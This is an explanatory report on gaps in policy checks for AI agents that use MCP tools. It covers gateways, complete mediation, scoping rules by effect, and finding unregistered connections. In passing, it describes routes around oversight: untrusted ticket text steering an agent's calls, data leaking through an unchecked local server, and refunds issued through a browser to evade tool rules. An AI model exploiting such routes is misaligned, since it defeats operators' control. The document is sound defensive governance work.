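# Gaps in governance coverage where AI agents connect to tools

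## How an agent reaches a tool and where a policy check can sit

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks actions and other software carries them out. The model produces only text, so it needs tools to look up an order, send a message or move money. Tools are functions in outside systems that the agent's software runs when the model's output names them. A tool connection is any route by which an agent can read from or act on a system outside the model. Organisations that deploy agents often put a policy check on these connections so that software or a person can stop an action before it happens. The check may work as designed and still miss actions. Governance coverage means which of the agent's possible actions pass through the check.

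Many tool connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for messages between AI applications and outside tools. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released it in November 2024 and, as TechInformed reports, later donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation fund that Anthropic set up with Block and OpenAI. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of MCP's software kits a month. Downloads are a poor guide to how many agents hold live connections. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), cites a study of public MCP repositories that found 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share of tools that take actions. Agents also connect to outside tools without MCP, through ordinary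 programming interfaces, command lines and browsers.

### A retailer's support agent

In an invented example, support staff at a kitchen goods retailer work in a desktop application that contains an agent. When a customer's message arrives, the agent looks up information and acts while a staff member watches. The agent has five tool connections.

| Connection | What the agent can do through it | Where the server runs | Passes the gateway? |
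|---|---|---|---|
| Order database | Read orders, addresses and delivery dates | Company network | Yes |
| Ticket system | Read and update support tickets and their attachments | Supplier's cloud | Yes |
| Payment service | Look up payments, issue refunds | Supplier's cloud | Yes |
| Mail service | Send mail to any address | Supplier's cloud | Yes |
| File search | Search and read files on the laptop | Each staff laptop | No |

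The gateway is a program on the retailer's network that receives requests for the first four servers and forwards them, and it is where the retailer's policy rules run. One rule limits the agent to the orders and tickets of the customer whose request is open, and another lets it send mail only to the address on that customer's account. The privacy team wrote the policy without a rule about refunds, and a call that matches no rule goes through. Staff installed the file-search server themselves so that the agent could find product manuals saved on their laptops.

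### From the customer's words to the refund

MCP divides the work among three components: hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application that runs the model, here the support staff's desktop application. It creates clients, which speak the protocol, and each client connects to exactly one server, the program that offers tools or data. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host controls which connections exist, handles the user's authorization decisions and enforces security policy. A server receives only the information it needs for its own work and has no access to the whole conversation or to other servers. The payment server can refuse a refund above some limit, but it has no access to the ticket in which the customer asked for the money, or to a file that the agent read a moment earlier. A rule that depends on several connections has to run in the host or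 in a component that all of them pass through.

Suppose a customer writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The model first needs a list of available tools. Each client sends its server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema that formally specifies the tool's arguments. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows this list to change over time and to differ with the caller's permissions. Clients may keep a copy for a period that the server sets, which is five minutes in the specification's example. The host then gives the model the customer's message and the tool descriptions.

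The model outputs a proposed call with the tool name `find_order` and the argument 4417. Nothing has happened outside the model, and the host can still discard the proposal. If the host accepts it, the client sends the server a `tools/call` request with the name and the argument. The server queries the order database and returns a result, which the client passes to the model. The model now has the price and delivery date in its context and proposes a second call, `issue_refund`, for 3,800 pence. The client sends it, and the payment server instructs the payment service, which transfers the money. A third call, to a third server, mails the customer. All three calls followed from her one sentence, and she did not choose any of them.

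The effect of the second call is to move money. An effect is what a call does to data, money, people or systems, and the tool's name may not reveal it. Lookups have effects too. Surapani and colleagues define a tool invocation as any request, mediated by a model, that causes an outside system to read, write, compute, transmit or otherwise act on information. They hold that reads and writes both need authorization, even though their consequences differ. They also point out that a tool endpoint is a source of untrusted content as well as a target of access. The text of a ticket attachment enters the model's context alongside the order data and can influence the next call the model proposes.

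The sequence can include further steps. A server can respond to a call with a request for more input, such as a confirmation. The client then resends the original call with the answers and a new request number. A result can also contain a link to more data, which the client may fetch later.

### Local and remote servers

A local server runs on the same machine as the host. The client starts it as a subprocess and exchanges lines of text with it through its standard input and output (stdio). A remote server runs elsewhere on a network, and the client sends it each message as an HTTP POST, an ordinary web request, to a single address. Model Context Protocol (2026) defines these two standard transports and also permits custom ones.

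Local and remote servers add tools to the same list, so where a server runs does not affect the model's choice. A gateway can inspect or stop a request to a remote server, but messages to a local server never leave the laptop, so the retailer's gateway cannot check calls to file search. A local server can still affect systems elsewhere. If it contacts an outside service, that traffic crosses the network, but it looks like any other program's traffic and lacks MCP's labels.

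### What the protocol leaves to implementers

In MCP's specification, MUST marks an obligation, SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may depart from with good reason, and MAY marks an option. Servers MUST validate inputs, implement access controls, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs. Most of the safeguards closest to a policy check are recommendations. According to Model Context Protocol, a human SHOULD be able to deny tool calls, and clients SHOULD ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, show the user the arguments before sending them, and log tool use for audit. A host can omit all of these recommended safeguards and still conform to the protocol.

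The overview page of the November 2025 revision of Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) says that hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool, but the "must" is in lower case, and the page gives such words their formal sense only in capitals. The page also states that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and recommends that implementers build consent, authorization and access controls into their own applications.

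A protocol defines the form of messages, and a `tools/call` message can look the same whether a person approved it, a policy permitted it or nobody checked it. The July 2026 texts leave this limitation in place because they still only recommend human oversight and keep authorization optional.

The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), issued in May 2026 before the July revision, reports that, given this freedom, many implementations omit authentication entirely, and many keep no logs or record only minimal operational data. Even where users approve a connection, the server's capabilities can often change later without a new approval. The guidance gives no counts, but the protocol's own rules support the point about changing capabilities, because they let a server alter its list of tools, and the rules on tools do not require the host to ask the user again.

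### What the July 2026 revision changed

The revision of 28 July 2026 mainly changed how requests travel and did less to settle who decides about them. Previously, a client opened a remote connection with a handshake, and the server could issue a session identifier that the client attached to every later request. This tied the client to one running copy of the server, or required the copies to share their session records. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of the handshake and the session. Each request now carries its own protocol version and client capabilities, and any copy of the server can answer it. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, returns an identifier, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument.

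A policy check on the network is now easier to build because the Model Context Protocol requires HTTP requests to name the method and the tool in two headers, `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name`. A gateway can therefore authorize a call without opening the message body (Model Context Protocol release announcement, 2026). Servers reject a request if its headers and body don't match (Model Context Protocol release candidate post).

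The retailer's gateway can thus identify a call to `issue_refund` from a header. It cannot distinguish a £5 refund from a £5,000 one by that header alone, because the amount is an argument. A server's developer may mark an argument so that clients also copy it into a header, but only if the argument is a string, an integer or a true/false value. An amount in whole pence would qualify, but a decimal number would not. If an argument isn't copied into a header, the gateway has to read the body to check it. Header checks don't work on stdio connections, which have no HTTP headers.

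MCP launched without an authorization framework (Dhamsania, 2026, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*). The maintainers added one in March 2025, based on OAuth 2.1, a standard for delegated access. In June 2025 they required clients to state which server a token is for, so that a malicious server could not obtain tokens meant for another service.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) keeps authorization optional. If a remote server uses it, the client must send an access token with every HTTP request, and the server must refuse tokens that were not issued for it. Local servers instead take their credentials from the environment, meaning settings already on the machine.

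The July revision tightened the details:

- When an authorization server identifies itself in its response, the client must compare that identity with the one it expected.
- Clients may not reuse credentials from one authorization server with another.
- Dynamic Client Registration, by which a client signs itself up with an authorization server, is now deprecated. Its successor relies on a document that describes the client and sits at a web address.

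The Agentic AI Foundation presents the changes as clarifications of how established OAuth practice applies to MCP, which seems fair. The changes give a server better grounds for trusting a token. A token shows that a client may use a server, and its OAuth scopes, which are permissions written into the token such as `files:read`, limit the kinds of operation the client may request. Neither determines whether the agent should refund order 4417. Surapani and colleagues likewise say that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request.

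Older connections will remain in use for some time. The Agentic AI Foundation wrote in July that most enterprises were running the November 2025 revision. A gateway that relies on the new headers will therefore receive requests without them, and its operator has to decide how to handle those requests.

### Decisions, permits and complete mediation

The policy layer determines whether a particular refund should go ahead. It consists of the components that decide whether an agent may take an action, enforce the decision and record it. A policy decision starts from which agent is proposing the action, on whose behalf, and with which tool and arguments. The result may be a refusal, a referral to a person, or a permit, which allows that particular action. To take effect, the decision needs an enforcement point, a place on the route to the tool where something can stop the call. This can be in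 the host, at a gateway, in the server or in the system behind the server. At the retailer, the gateway both makes and enforces the decision, though separate programs could do the two jobs.

The usual standard for such an arrangement is complete mediation, a long-established computer security principle that requires a system to check every access, every time. Approving a server once and trusting all its later calls does not meet the standard, and neither does checking most but not all of the routes to a tool. Surapani and colleagues apply the principle to agents by making the decision at each tool invocation rather than granting a broad credential at the start. They do not claim the principle is new, but they find its application lacking and name run-time enforcement as one of the main unresolved gaps in the work they reviewed.

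Complete mediation is demanding, and an organisation may reasonably decide that some harmless lookups do not need a check, but it should then say so. The policy scope (unrelated to an OAuth scope) is the set of connections and actions that the policy layer is meant to check, and it may be much smaller than the set of things the agent can do. Evidence that a gateway checks every call it receives does not show whether calls that bypass it are checked, or whether it has a rule for every call.

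### Three gaps in coverage

An out-of-scope connection is a working tool connection that the policy layer does not check, such as the one to the retailer's file-search server. Such connections seem to be common. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that, at most of the enterprises whose platform teams it had talked to, developers had connected a dozen servers to their coding agents before those teams could ask a question. This impression comes from conversations, not a survey, but it fits with how easily a developer can start a local server. The gateway's log will not reveal the gap, because a connection that bypasses the gateway looks the same there as one that nobody uses. Data from an unchecked connection can also leave through a checked one. The retailer's agent might read a salary spreadsheet on a laptop and copy a line of it into a reply to a customer, and the gateway would issue a permit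 because the address matches the customer's account. To close the gap, the retailer has to put an enforcement point on the route to file search or remove the connection.

A post-check action is a retrieval or effect that follows a permit without a check of its own. Suppose the gateway permits the agent to read a ticket, and the result includes a link to an attachment. The client may then fetch the attachment with a `resources/read` request or go straight to the linked address, and a rule written for `tools/call` covers neither. Delay can create a similar gap. Under Tasks, an MCP extension for long-running work, a server may answer a call with a reference to a task and finish the job later. According to the Model Context Protocol post, the server decides when to do this. A refund that the gateway permits on Monday might go out on Tuesday, after the customer's bank has reversed the payment.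 A server can also call further systems unknown to the client. In all of these cases the log shows a valid permit, so an auditor has to compare the permit with what happened afterwards. The remedy is to check the later step separately, or to issue a permit with terms that cover that step and enforce them when it occurs.

The remaining gap is a policy scope that leaves out consequential actions, those whose effects are costly, hard to undo or felt by someone outside the task. In the retailer's case, the refund call reaches a working gateway, but no rule applies to it. A monthly report could truthfully state that the gateway had applied the policy to every request it received, even though the policy would have let the agent refund any amount on any order. Better routing or more precise permits would not help. Until somebody decides that refunds belong in the policy and writes the rule, the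 only limit on a refund is whatever the payment service imposes. The omission need not be careless, since the privacy team wrote rules for the customer records it is responsible for and may have assumed that the finance department had dealt with payments.

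## Deciding which actions the policy must cover

Someone has to write down a policy's scope before software can enforce it. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a specification file with a "behavioral envelope" that states which tools, data sources and outside addresses each agent may use, and where a person must approve. In the paper's sample file, a researcher agent may search files, read them and fetch web addresses, but it needs human approval for any call to `write_note`. Every line of such a file could match the running system, and the file could still omit the actions that matter most, because it contains only what its writers thought to include.

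### A policy that covers 99% of calls

Suppose the retailer's gateway receives 10,000 calls in a month. Of these, 9,400 read orders, tickets or payments, 500 edit tickets, 80 send mail and 20 issue refunds. Before the privacy team added its rule on mail, the policy covered only reads and ticket edits, which make up 9,900 calls, or 99%.

The retailer treats sending mail and issuing refunds as its consequential actions, because nobody can recall a sent message and refunded money is hard to recover. The policy covers none of those 100 calls. The 99% figure is accurate, but it weights a delivery-date lookup the same as a payment.

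Adding the mail rule raises coverage to 99.8% of all calls and 80% of consequential ones, but coverage measured in pounds paid out is zero with or without the rule. The coverage rate, meaning the share of effects that an auditor can match to a prior decision, therefore needs to be calculated separately for each kind of effect.

Tools that act make up a growing share of what developers download. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), the study of 177,436 public MCP tools that Surapani and colleagues cite, used a language model to sort the tools into three classes. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model. Action tools rose from 27% of monthly downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, although they were 36% of the tools published. The number of servers that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578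 in February 2026.

These figures are based on downloads, which record installations rather than calls, and Stein credits each installation to every tool on the server. An agent with many action tools may still use most of its calls to read data, as the retailer's agent does. A percentage of all calls is least informative for that kind of agent.

### Server, tool, argument, effect

The retailer could write its rules about servers, tools, arguments or effects. Each choice leaves something unchecked.

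| Unit of scope | Example rule | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Server | The agent may use the payment server | Every tool on the server, including tools added later |
| Tool | The agent may not call `issue_refund` | The same effect through a different tool |
| Argument | `issue_refund` may not exceed £50 | Repeated calls under the limit, and effects that no argument reveals |
| Effect | No money leaves the company without a permit | Effects that nobody listed or that a tool's description omits |

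A rule that covers a whole server is easy to write and enforce. Blocking a server works well, since an agent with no connection to the payment server cannot issue refunds through it. Allowing one is very loose control, because it permits every tool on the server. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the tool lists of 4,838 remote servers in the official MCP registry and found a median of 11 tools per server. Approving a typical server therefore means approving about 11 tools at once, plus any its operator adds later. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, make the same criticism of network rules, since permission to reach a payments service does not specify which payments the agent may make.

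Rules about tools are tighter, but they work only if each effect comes from a single tool. Suppose the ticket system emails the customer whenever the agent posts a public reply. Then `update_ticket` also sends email, and a rule about `send_mail` doesn't cover those emails. Some of the 500 ticket edits should then be grouped with the 80 emails.

Real applications have similar gaps. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced the default settings of 41 open-source hosts and agent development kits. One of them, Cherry Studio, asks for approval only before running certain listed tools on its own preset file server, so an ordinary delete call to a server the user has added runs without a prompt.

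General-purpose tools weaken tool-level rules further. Stein observes that a tool for transferring cryptocurrency has clear risks, whereas a browser tool can download either a necessary file or malware. If the retailer's agent had a browser and a staff login, it could issue a refund on the payment service's website without calling `issue_refund`. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads in Stein's data, and 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers involved tools that can act.

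Rules on arguments come closer to what the retailer cares about. Oswal and Cadeddu hold that what needs checking in an agent's action is usually its parameters, such as the recipient of an email or the amount of a payment. But a rule applied to each call separately does not limit the total. Twenty refunds of £50 are each within the limit but add up to £1,000. Trofimov and Novikov describe a travel-booking agent with a budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Both calls succeed, and the agent exceeds its budget by €100. Surapani and colleagues name limits on such accumulated effects as one of the two main unresolved gaps in the work they reviewed. An argument also may not show how many people an action affects. For example, an email to `customers-uk` has one recipient in the call but may reach thousands of people.

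A rule about an effect, such as moving money, applies to every tool that can cause it, including one installed next month. But the enforcement point receives only a server, a tool name and some arguments, before the effect happens, so somebody must work out in advance which calls can cause which effects. Writing the policy in terms of effects and enforcing it through servers, tool names and arguments makes sense, provided that calls are matched to effects correctly.

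### How effects drop out in translation

Suppose the finance department writes a rule that the agent may refund only faulty items, to the card used to buy them, up to the price paid. An engineer adds `issue_refund` to the gateway's list of permitted tools, but the list doesn't include any of these three conditions. The payment supplier offers only one OAuth scope for making changes, `payments:write`, so the agent's token includes it. That scope also permits payments to new accounts, which finance never discussed. The token is valid and the tool is on the list, so neither check will show that the three conditions are missing.

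*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes the same loss of restrictions when an agent sends mail. A user allows an agent to send one approved summary to Alice, and the policy records both the content and the recipient. The system then issues a credential that permits sending mail but omits those limits. The mail service can validate the credential correctly and still deliver a different message to Bob. The remedy is to give the service the missing restrictions or to enforce them before the request reaches it.

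Zhou and Zhang state the requirement as a formula:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Every effect that the controls allow must lie within the approved policy, P. The controls, M(P), are the credentials and enforcement rules that implement P, and E(M(P)) is the set of effects they allow. The mapping α redescribes these effects in the policy's own terms so that they can be compared with ⟦P⟧, the set of everything the policy permits.

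At the retailer, the controls allow a £5,000 refund to a new card. α maps this to a refund above the price paid, to a card that was not used for the purchase. Finance's rule does not permit such a refund, so the condition fails even if the agent has never issued one. The formula is useful to an auditor because it depends on what the controls allow, regardless of what the agent has done so far.

The condition restricts the agent to permitted effects but doesn't require permitted actions to succeed, so controls that block every refund satisfy it while making the agent useless. It also takes the policy as given. Without finance's rule, the gateway lets refunds through, because it allows unmatched calls by default. If that default counts as part of the approved policy, a £5,000 refund lies within ⟦P⟧ and the condition holds. Zhou and Zhang treat capturing what the user permits and preserving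 it during execution as separate obligations. Their formula tests only the second, so it cannot detect an effect that nobody wrote a rule for. Refusing unmatched calls by default would help, because a missing refund rule would then block refunds and support staff would soon complain.

A program can check the condition only under three assumptions. First, the policy and the descriptions of tool effects must use a restricted logical language in which the program can always complete the comparison. Second, when it is unclear which resources an argument reaches, α must include every resource the argument might reach. Third, there must be no way around the controls, but the retailer's file-search connection already provides one.

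All of this relies on accurate descriptions of what tools do. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts", which would list the resources a tool may access, the data it may send and to whom, and the changes it may make. A contract that lists effects the tool cannot have blocks legitimate work, and one that omits real effects lets unauthorised actions through. The contract's owner also has to revise it when the tool changes. A tool that starts forwarding data to another company has a new effect, even if its name and arguments stay the same.

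Existing MCP metadata falls well short of this. A server may attach annotations to a tool, including true/false hints that it is read-only or destructive. In their census of 98,291 tools, Trofimov and Novikov found the destructive hint on 65.8%. The hint is meaningful only when the tool is not marked read-only, which leaves 12.9% of tools with a usable classification and 3.1% that declare a destructive operation. Excluding the one publisher that accounts for 45% of the tools hardly changes these last two figures. Even a correct hint does not distinguish a tool that deletes a draft from one that deletes a customer's account. Written descriptions add little. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) classifies only 7% of the descriptions of 1,856 tools as security-aware.

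Some descriptions are also wrong. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 19,200 tool descriptions with their code, using a detector based on a language model, which flagged 9.93% as inconsistent. Most mismatches concerned the tool's purpose, typically a promised function that the code lacks, so the share with a hidden effect is smaller. They illustrate a hidden effect with a weather tool that also stores the city the user asked about, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service.

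The retailer probably can't write contracts for every tool, but it could for the few that move money or send messages. Where it can't inspect a supplier's code, Zhou and Zhang suggest testing the tool in a sandbox while tracking its outgoing data, and marking any uncertain effects as uncertain.

### Fixed lists of action types

An organization that buys a governance product must still decide which actions its policy covers. The product may come with a fixed list of action types, such as reading a record or sending a message. Oswal and Cadeddu, who work for a company that builds such a product, argue that no vendor can complete the list, because the customer defines the tools and a model chooses among them while the agent is running. In one of their examples, an agent refunds an order. If the list has no type for refunds, the action is what they call "ungovernable" until the vendor releases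 an update. Meanwhile, the product either blocks every refund or allows every refund. An administrator might also file refunds under "edit record", but then a rule written for ticket edits would apply to them.

In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, each customer writes its own action types. When an agent attempts an undefined action, the system refuses it and records the attempt, and an operator decides whether to define it. The record includes the names of the parameters but not their values, since nobody has yet decided which values are safe to store. The system keeps one row per action type so that repeated attempts by a refused agent don't fill the table. Definitions can change, so each log entry has to point to the version in force at the time.

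The argument against fixed lists is convincing, but there is little evidence for this remedy. Oswal and Cadeddu describe private pilots and offer no evaluation. The remedy also depends on refusing undefined actions by default. The retailer's gateway would let an undefined refund through, and no operator would learn that a definition was missing. An agent that never asks for authorization leaves no record either. A customer can also define an action type badly, for instance by classing every use of `update_ticket` as an edit when some uses send mail.

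Broad categories also become outdated quickly. Stein counts about 4,888 public tools in January 2025 and 177,000 thirteen months later, and expects the class of action tools to become too coarse as more tools fall into it. Stein suggests finer distinctions, including how reversible and how consequential an action is, which would sort actions by their effects.

### The case for a narrow scope

There are good reasons to check fewer actions. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that the enforcement point in their design adds delay to every request, and that each workload needs an extra program beside it to establish its identity. If the system refuses whatever it cannot check, an outage of the policy service blocks every request that needs a check. At the retailer, staff would then be unable to look up an order for a customer on the telephone.

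Requiring approval for more actions also risks approval fatigue. Yao and colleagues paired 269 destructive tools with 25 applications and found that 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced approval. If every application asked the user before running any tool not annotated as read-only or non-destructive, that share would fall to 5.4%, all of it involving destructive tools annotated as safe. But users would also see many more needless prompts. For tools that a search program had flagged as possibly destructive but that proved harmless on inspection, the share of pairs in which the application asks would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. People who see that many needless prompts will probably start approving without reading.

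These drawbacks justify fewer interruptions and faster checks, but not leaving refunds out of the policy. The policy can cover an action without requiring a person to approve it each time, because software can decide a routine read in the background. The retailer's first policy checked 9,900 of the 10,000 monthly calls but skipped the 100 most consequential ones. If each human approval took a minute, approving those 100 calls would take an hour and 40 minutes a month, including 20 minutes for refunds, while approving all 10,000 would take about 167 hours.

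Operators can avoid some of the remaining burden. Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval when several calls carry out one decision and its conditions still hold. An operator can also set different behaviour for different actions during an outage, so that order lookups continue while refunds wait. It may then be reasonable to leave harmless lookups out of the policy, as long as someone has considered which lookups are harmless.

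### Oversight, convenience and design

When the scope omits a consequential action, the policy file seldom shows why. Sometimes nobody thought of it, often because two parties each relied on the other to cover it, as the retailer's privacy and finance teams may have done. Yao and colleagues cite a server for QGIS, a mapping program, that skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". But 16 of the 25 applications they examined had no approval step by default.

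In other cases, somebody knew about the action but left it out of the policy because the rule was hard to write or slowed people down. These exclusions tend to begin as temporary measures.

Exclusion by design means that someone decided the policy should not cover the action. The decision may be sound, for example if Finance already relies on a limit inside the payment service and a daily review of refunds, and sees no use in a second check. It may also be self-serving, if a manager wants refunds to proceed without scrutiny or wants to report 99% coverage.

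People rarely write down a bad reason, so an auditor has to work from other records:

- **Dates.** If `issue_refund` first appeared in the server's tool list in March and nobody has revised the policy since January, oversight is the likely explanation.
- **Earlier versions of the policy.** A refund rule that someone tested in May and removed after complaints about delay suggests convenience, especially if a ticket to restore it is still open.
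- **Decisions and correspondence.** A signed risk acceptance that names another control supports a sound design decision. The auditor should check that the other control exists and works.
- **Reporting.** If refunds left the scope shortly before a coverage target fell due, the auditor should ask who requested the change.

None of these records proves intent. Trofimov and Novikov do not claim that the annotations they counted reflect what the writers intended, and Shi and colleagues count a false description whether or not anyone meant to mislead. An auditor can likewise write that no record shows anyone considering refunds, which others can check. If the gap is still open after the auditor has reported it in writing, the reason is no longer that people overlooked it.

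### Writing the scope from effects

The retailer can avoid most of these problems by leaving its list of tools until the third step.

1. **List the effects.** Ask the people responsible for money, customer data, outgoing messages and records what an agent could do that would cause them trouble. A list drawn from tool names would reproduce the tools' own omissions.

2. **Rank the effects by consequence.** For each one, ask what it could cost, who would feel it, and what would remain after someone tried to correct it. The last question matters because a reversal may be incomplete. Trofimov and Novikov give the case of a supplier who acts on an offer before the sender withdraws it: the withdrawal succeeds and the supplier's action stands. Frequency has no place in the ranking. Nor is the occupation that a tool serves a reliable guide, since Stein found that tools for high-stakes occupations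 typically support lower-stakes parts of the work.

3. **Map each effect to every tool that can cause it.** Include side effects, automatic processes that a call can start, and combinations of calls. The mapping can only include connections that the organisation knows about. For the retailer it might begin like this, with the most serious effects first:

| Effect | Tools that can cause it |
|---|---|
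| Money leaves the company | `issue_refund`; `update_ticket`, if a change of status starts an automatic refund |
| Customer or staff data reaches the wrong person | `send_mail` or a public reply through `update_ticket`, after any read, including file search |
| A message goes to a customer | `send_mail`; `update_ticket` with a public reply |
| A support record changes | `update_ticket` |

4. **Require a written reason and a named owner for each exclusion.** The entry should describe the excluded effect, any other control that limits it, and the date or event that will prompt a review. The retailer might exclude lookups of delivery dates for the open order, because the staff member can already see them, with the head of support as owner and a review if the order database adds new fields. "Low volume" would not be an adequate reason for excluding refunds, since 20 calls can move a great deal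 of money. Whether or not the retailer publishes its exclusions, an action stays in scope if nobody will sign for leaving it out.

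## Finding the connections that exist

MCP does little to help an organisation find out which tool connections it has. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out that MCP does not require servers to be registered or audited, so a developer can add one to a configuration file without approval. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) notes that connecting two systems used to take engineers who read the interface's specification and reviewed its security. With MCP, users can make the connection themselves.

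An organisation therefore has to search for connections. The five main places to look are host configuration files, lists of registered servers, the network, outgoing traffic, and the credentials its systems have issued. The table gives the usual result of each search for five kinds of connection that are easy to miss.

| Method | Local server (stdio) | Direct call to a web interface | Shell | Browser | Connector in bought software |
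|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration files | Found | Missed | Found if an MCP server provides it | Found if an MCP server provides it | Usually missed |
| Registered servers | Found if someone registered it | Missed | Missed if built into the host | Missed if built into the host | Found if an administration page lists it |
| Network scan | Missed | Missed | Found only if a network server offers it | Found only if a network server offers it | Missed |
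| Outgoing traffic | Its onward traffic only | Destination found | Commands that use the network | Destination found, mixed with staff browsing | Missed if it runs in the supplier's cloud |
| Issued credentials | Found if it has its own | Found if it has its own key | Missed if it uses a staff login | Missed if it uses a staff login | Found if it has its own grant |

### Configuration files and registered servers

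The host is the best place to start, because it needs a list of the servers to connect to. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes a typical entry as containing a command and its arguments for a local server, or a web address for a remote one. At the retailer, a script that collected these entries from staff laptops would find the file-search server.

Locating the files takes more work than reading them. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) examined 1,723 host applications from GitHub and found that 85.2% keep their server list in a file, but the file has no standard name. NextChat uses `mcp_config.json`, while ChatMCP uses `mcp_server.json` on desktops and phones and the browser's own storage on the web. The script should therefore search for the contents of an entry instead of a particular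 file name, though it will still miss hosts that keep the list somewhere else. Searching laptops for MCP's official software kits would also miss some hosts, since 18.9% of the applications communicate with servers through their own code. These are open-source projects, and commercial hosts may differ.

An agent may not use every server that has an entry, since 77.2% of applications in the same sample let someone switch servers or tools on and off. The host's log may show which servers the agent has called, because 90.8% of the applications log at least some MCP activity. The inventory should still keep dormant entries, as a user can switch them back on.

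Lists of registered servers are quicker to obtain. The retailer's gateway has a list of the servers it forwards to, and bought products often have an administration page that shows their connectors. These lists tend to name an owner, which configuration files rarely do. But they contain only what somebody registered, so they are more useful to compare with the other searches than to use alone as an inventory.

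### Network scans

The NSA advises organisations to scan their networks for MCP servers that lack authentication, have known flaws, run outside approved change control or have open traffic paths to the internet. Servers may change ports, so it recommends repeating the scan regularly and reporting what has changed since the last one.

A scan sends each address a message that only an MCP server would answer correctly. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a team mostly at Fudan University, tried this on the public internet in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected machines and sent each one an MCP handshake, and 7,973 gave valid replies. Two researchers reviewed a random 100 of these and found one false positive, so a valid reply is good evidence of an MCP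 server.

A missing reply is much weaker evidence that there is no server. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) used a similar handshake and did not count a server as confirmed if it answered with an authentication error. That is reasonable for a survey of strangers' machines, but a security team scanning its own network should follow up every such error. A scanner that sends only the handshake may also miss servers that support only the July 2026 revision, which dropped the handshake, so the scanner should also try a current request such as `tools/list`.

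Scanning by numerical address alone misses some MCP servers. In *MCP Servers on the Internet*, Censys, a company that scans the internet and sells the data, counted 12,520 reachable MCP services on 28 April 2026. Of these, 4,823 (38.5%) answered only if the request included the right hostname. Many servers can share one address, and Censys found 177 behind a single one. The scanner therefore needs a list of the organisation's hostnames, which can be drawn from its domain records and security certificates.

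Network scans cannot find a stdio server, because it does not listen on the network. The NSA also recommends that organisations prefer a local server when processing private data, but if an organisation follows that advice with stdio servers, its scans will miss the connections that reach its most sensitive data. Scans find programs that receive requests, not those that send them, so they also miss an agent that calls a supplier's web interface directly.

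### Outgoing traffic

Traffic logs show which outside systems the organisation's machines contact, whether or not they use MCP. The reviewer groups the destinations by machine and, where the logs record it, by the program that opened the connection. If a script on a finance laptop calls the payment supplier's web interface every few minutes, the logs will show that connection even though no MCP list includes it. Destinations that belong to consumer tunnelling services, which make a program on a personal computer reachable from the internet, are worth checking early.

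Encryption limits what the reviewer can learn from the log. Unless a proxy decrypts the traffic, the log contains a hostname and a volume of data but not the `Mcp-Name` header or the amount of a refund. An agent using the payment service's website produces nearly the same entries as a staff member using it. Laptops at home may not send their traffic through the company network, and a shell command that deletes local files produces no traffic.

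Connections in bought software are even harder to find. If the ticket supplier adds a connector that sends ticket text to a translation service, the data travel from one cloud to another without crossing the retailer's network.

The NSA recommends a filtering proxy for connections to outside parties, configured with specific addresses and access methods. The proxy also helps with the inventory, because its list of refused requests records attempted connections.

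### Issued credentials

The best evidence of a connector in bought software is often in the system the connector reaches. The translation connector needs permission to read tickets, so the ticket system's administration page may show a grant for it. The retailer can ask the owner of each system that holds money or customer data for every OAuth grant, API key and service account, and trace each one to a program and a person. This check finds connections whatever route their traffic takes.

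Some credentials are hard to trace. Orchid, which sells identity-security products, writes in The Hacker News that tokens written into code end up shared across agents, automated pipelines and environments. One API key in the list may therefore represent several connections, which only the service's usage log can separate. Client names can also be misleading, because clients supply their own under Dynamic Client Registration. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, 1,118 of the 2,428 servers with OAuth advertised support for this kind of registration.

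Other connections have no credential of their own. In the same study, 40.55% of live servers required no authentication. The retailer's file-search server runs with the permissions of whoever is logged in to the laptop. A shell or browser that the agent controls may do the same, in which case the payment service records the agent's refund as one made by a member of staff. To find these connections, someone has to examine the laptops to see which host applications are installed, which tools are built into them, and which other programs they start. Records of started programs are especially useful for finding local servers, because the client launches each one as a subprocess, whatever the configuration file is called.

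### Public registries and servers in use

In September 2026 Ox Security published a study of 15,465 public MCP servers, including findings on where they run. Muncaster (2026) reports in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* that the servers came from three registries: the official MCP registry, the Cline marketplace and GitHub's MCP registry. *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article in The Hacker News by the leader of Ox's research team, says there were five registries. Both articles give the same totals.

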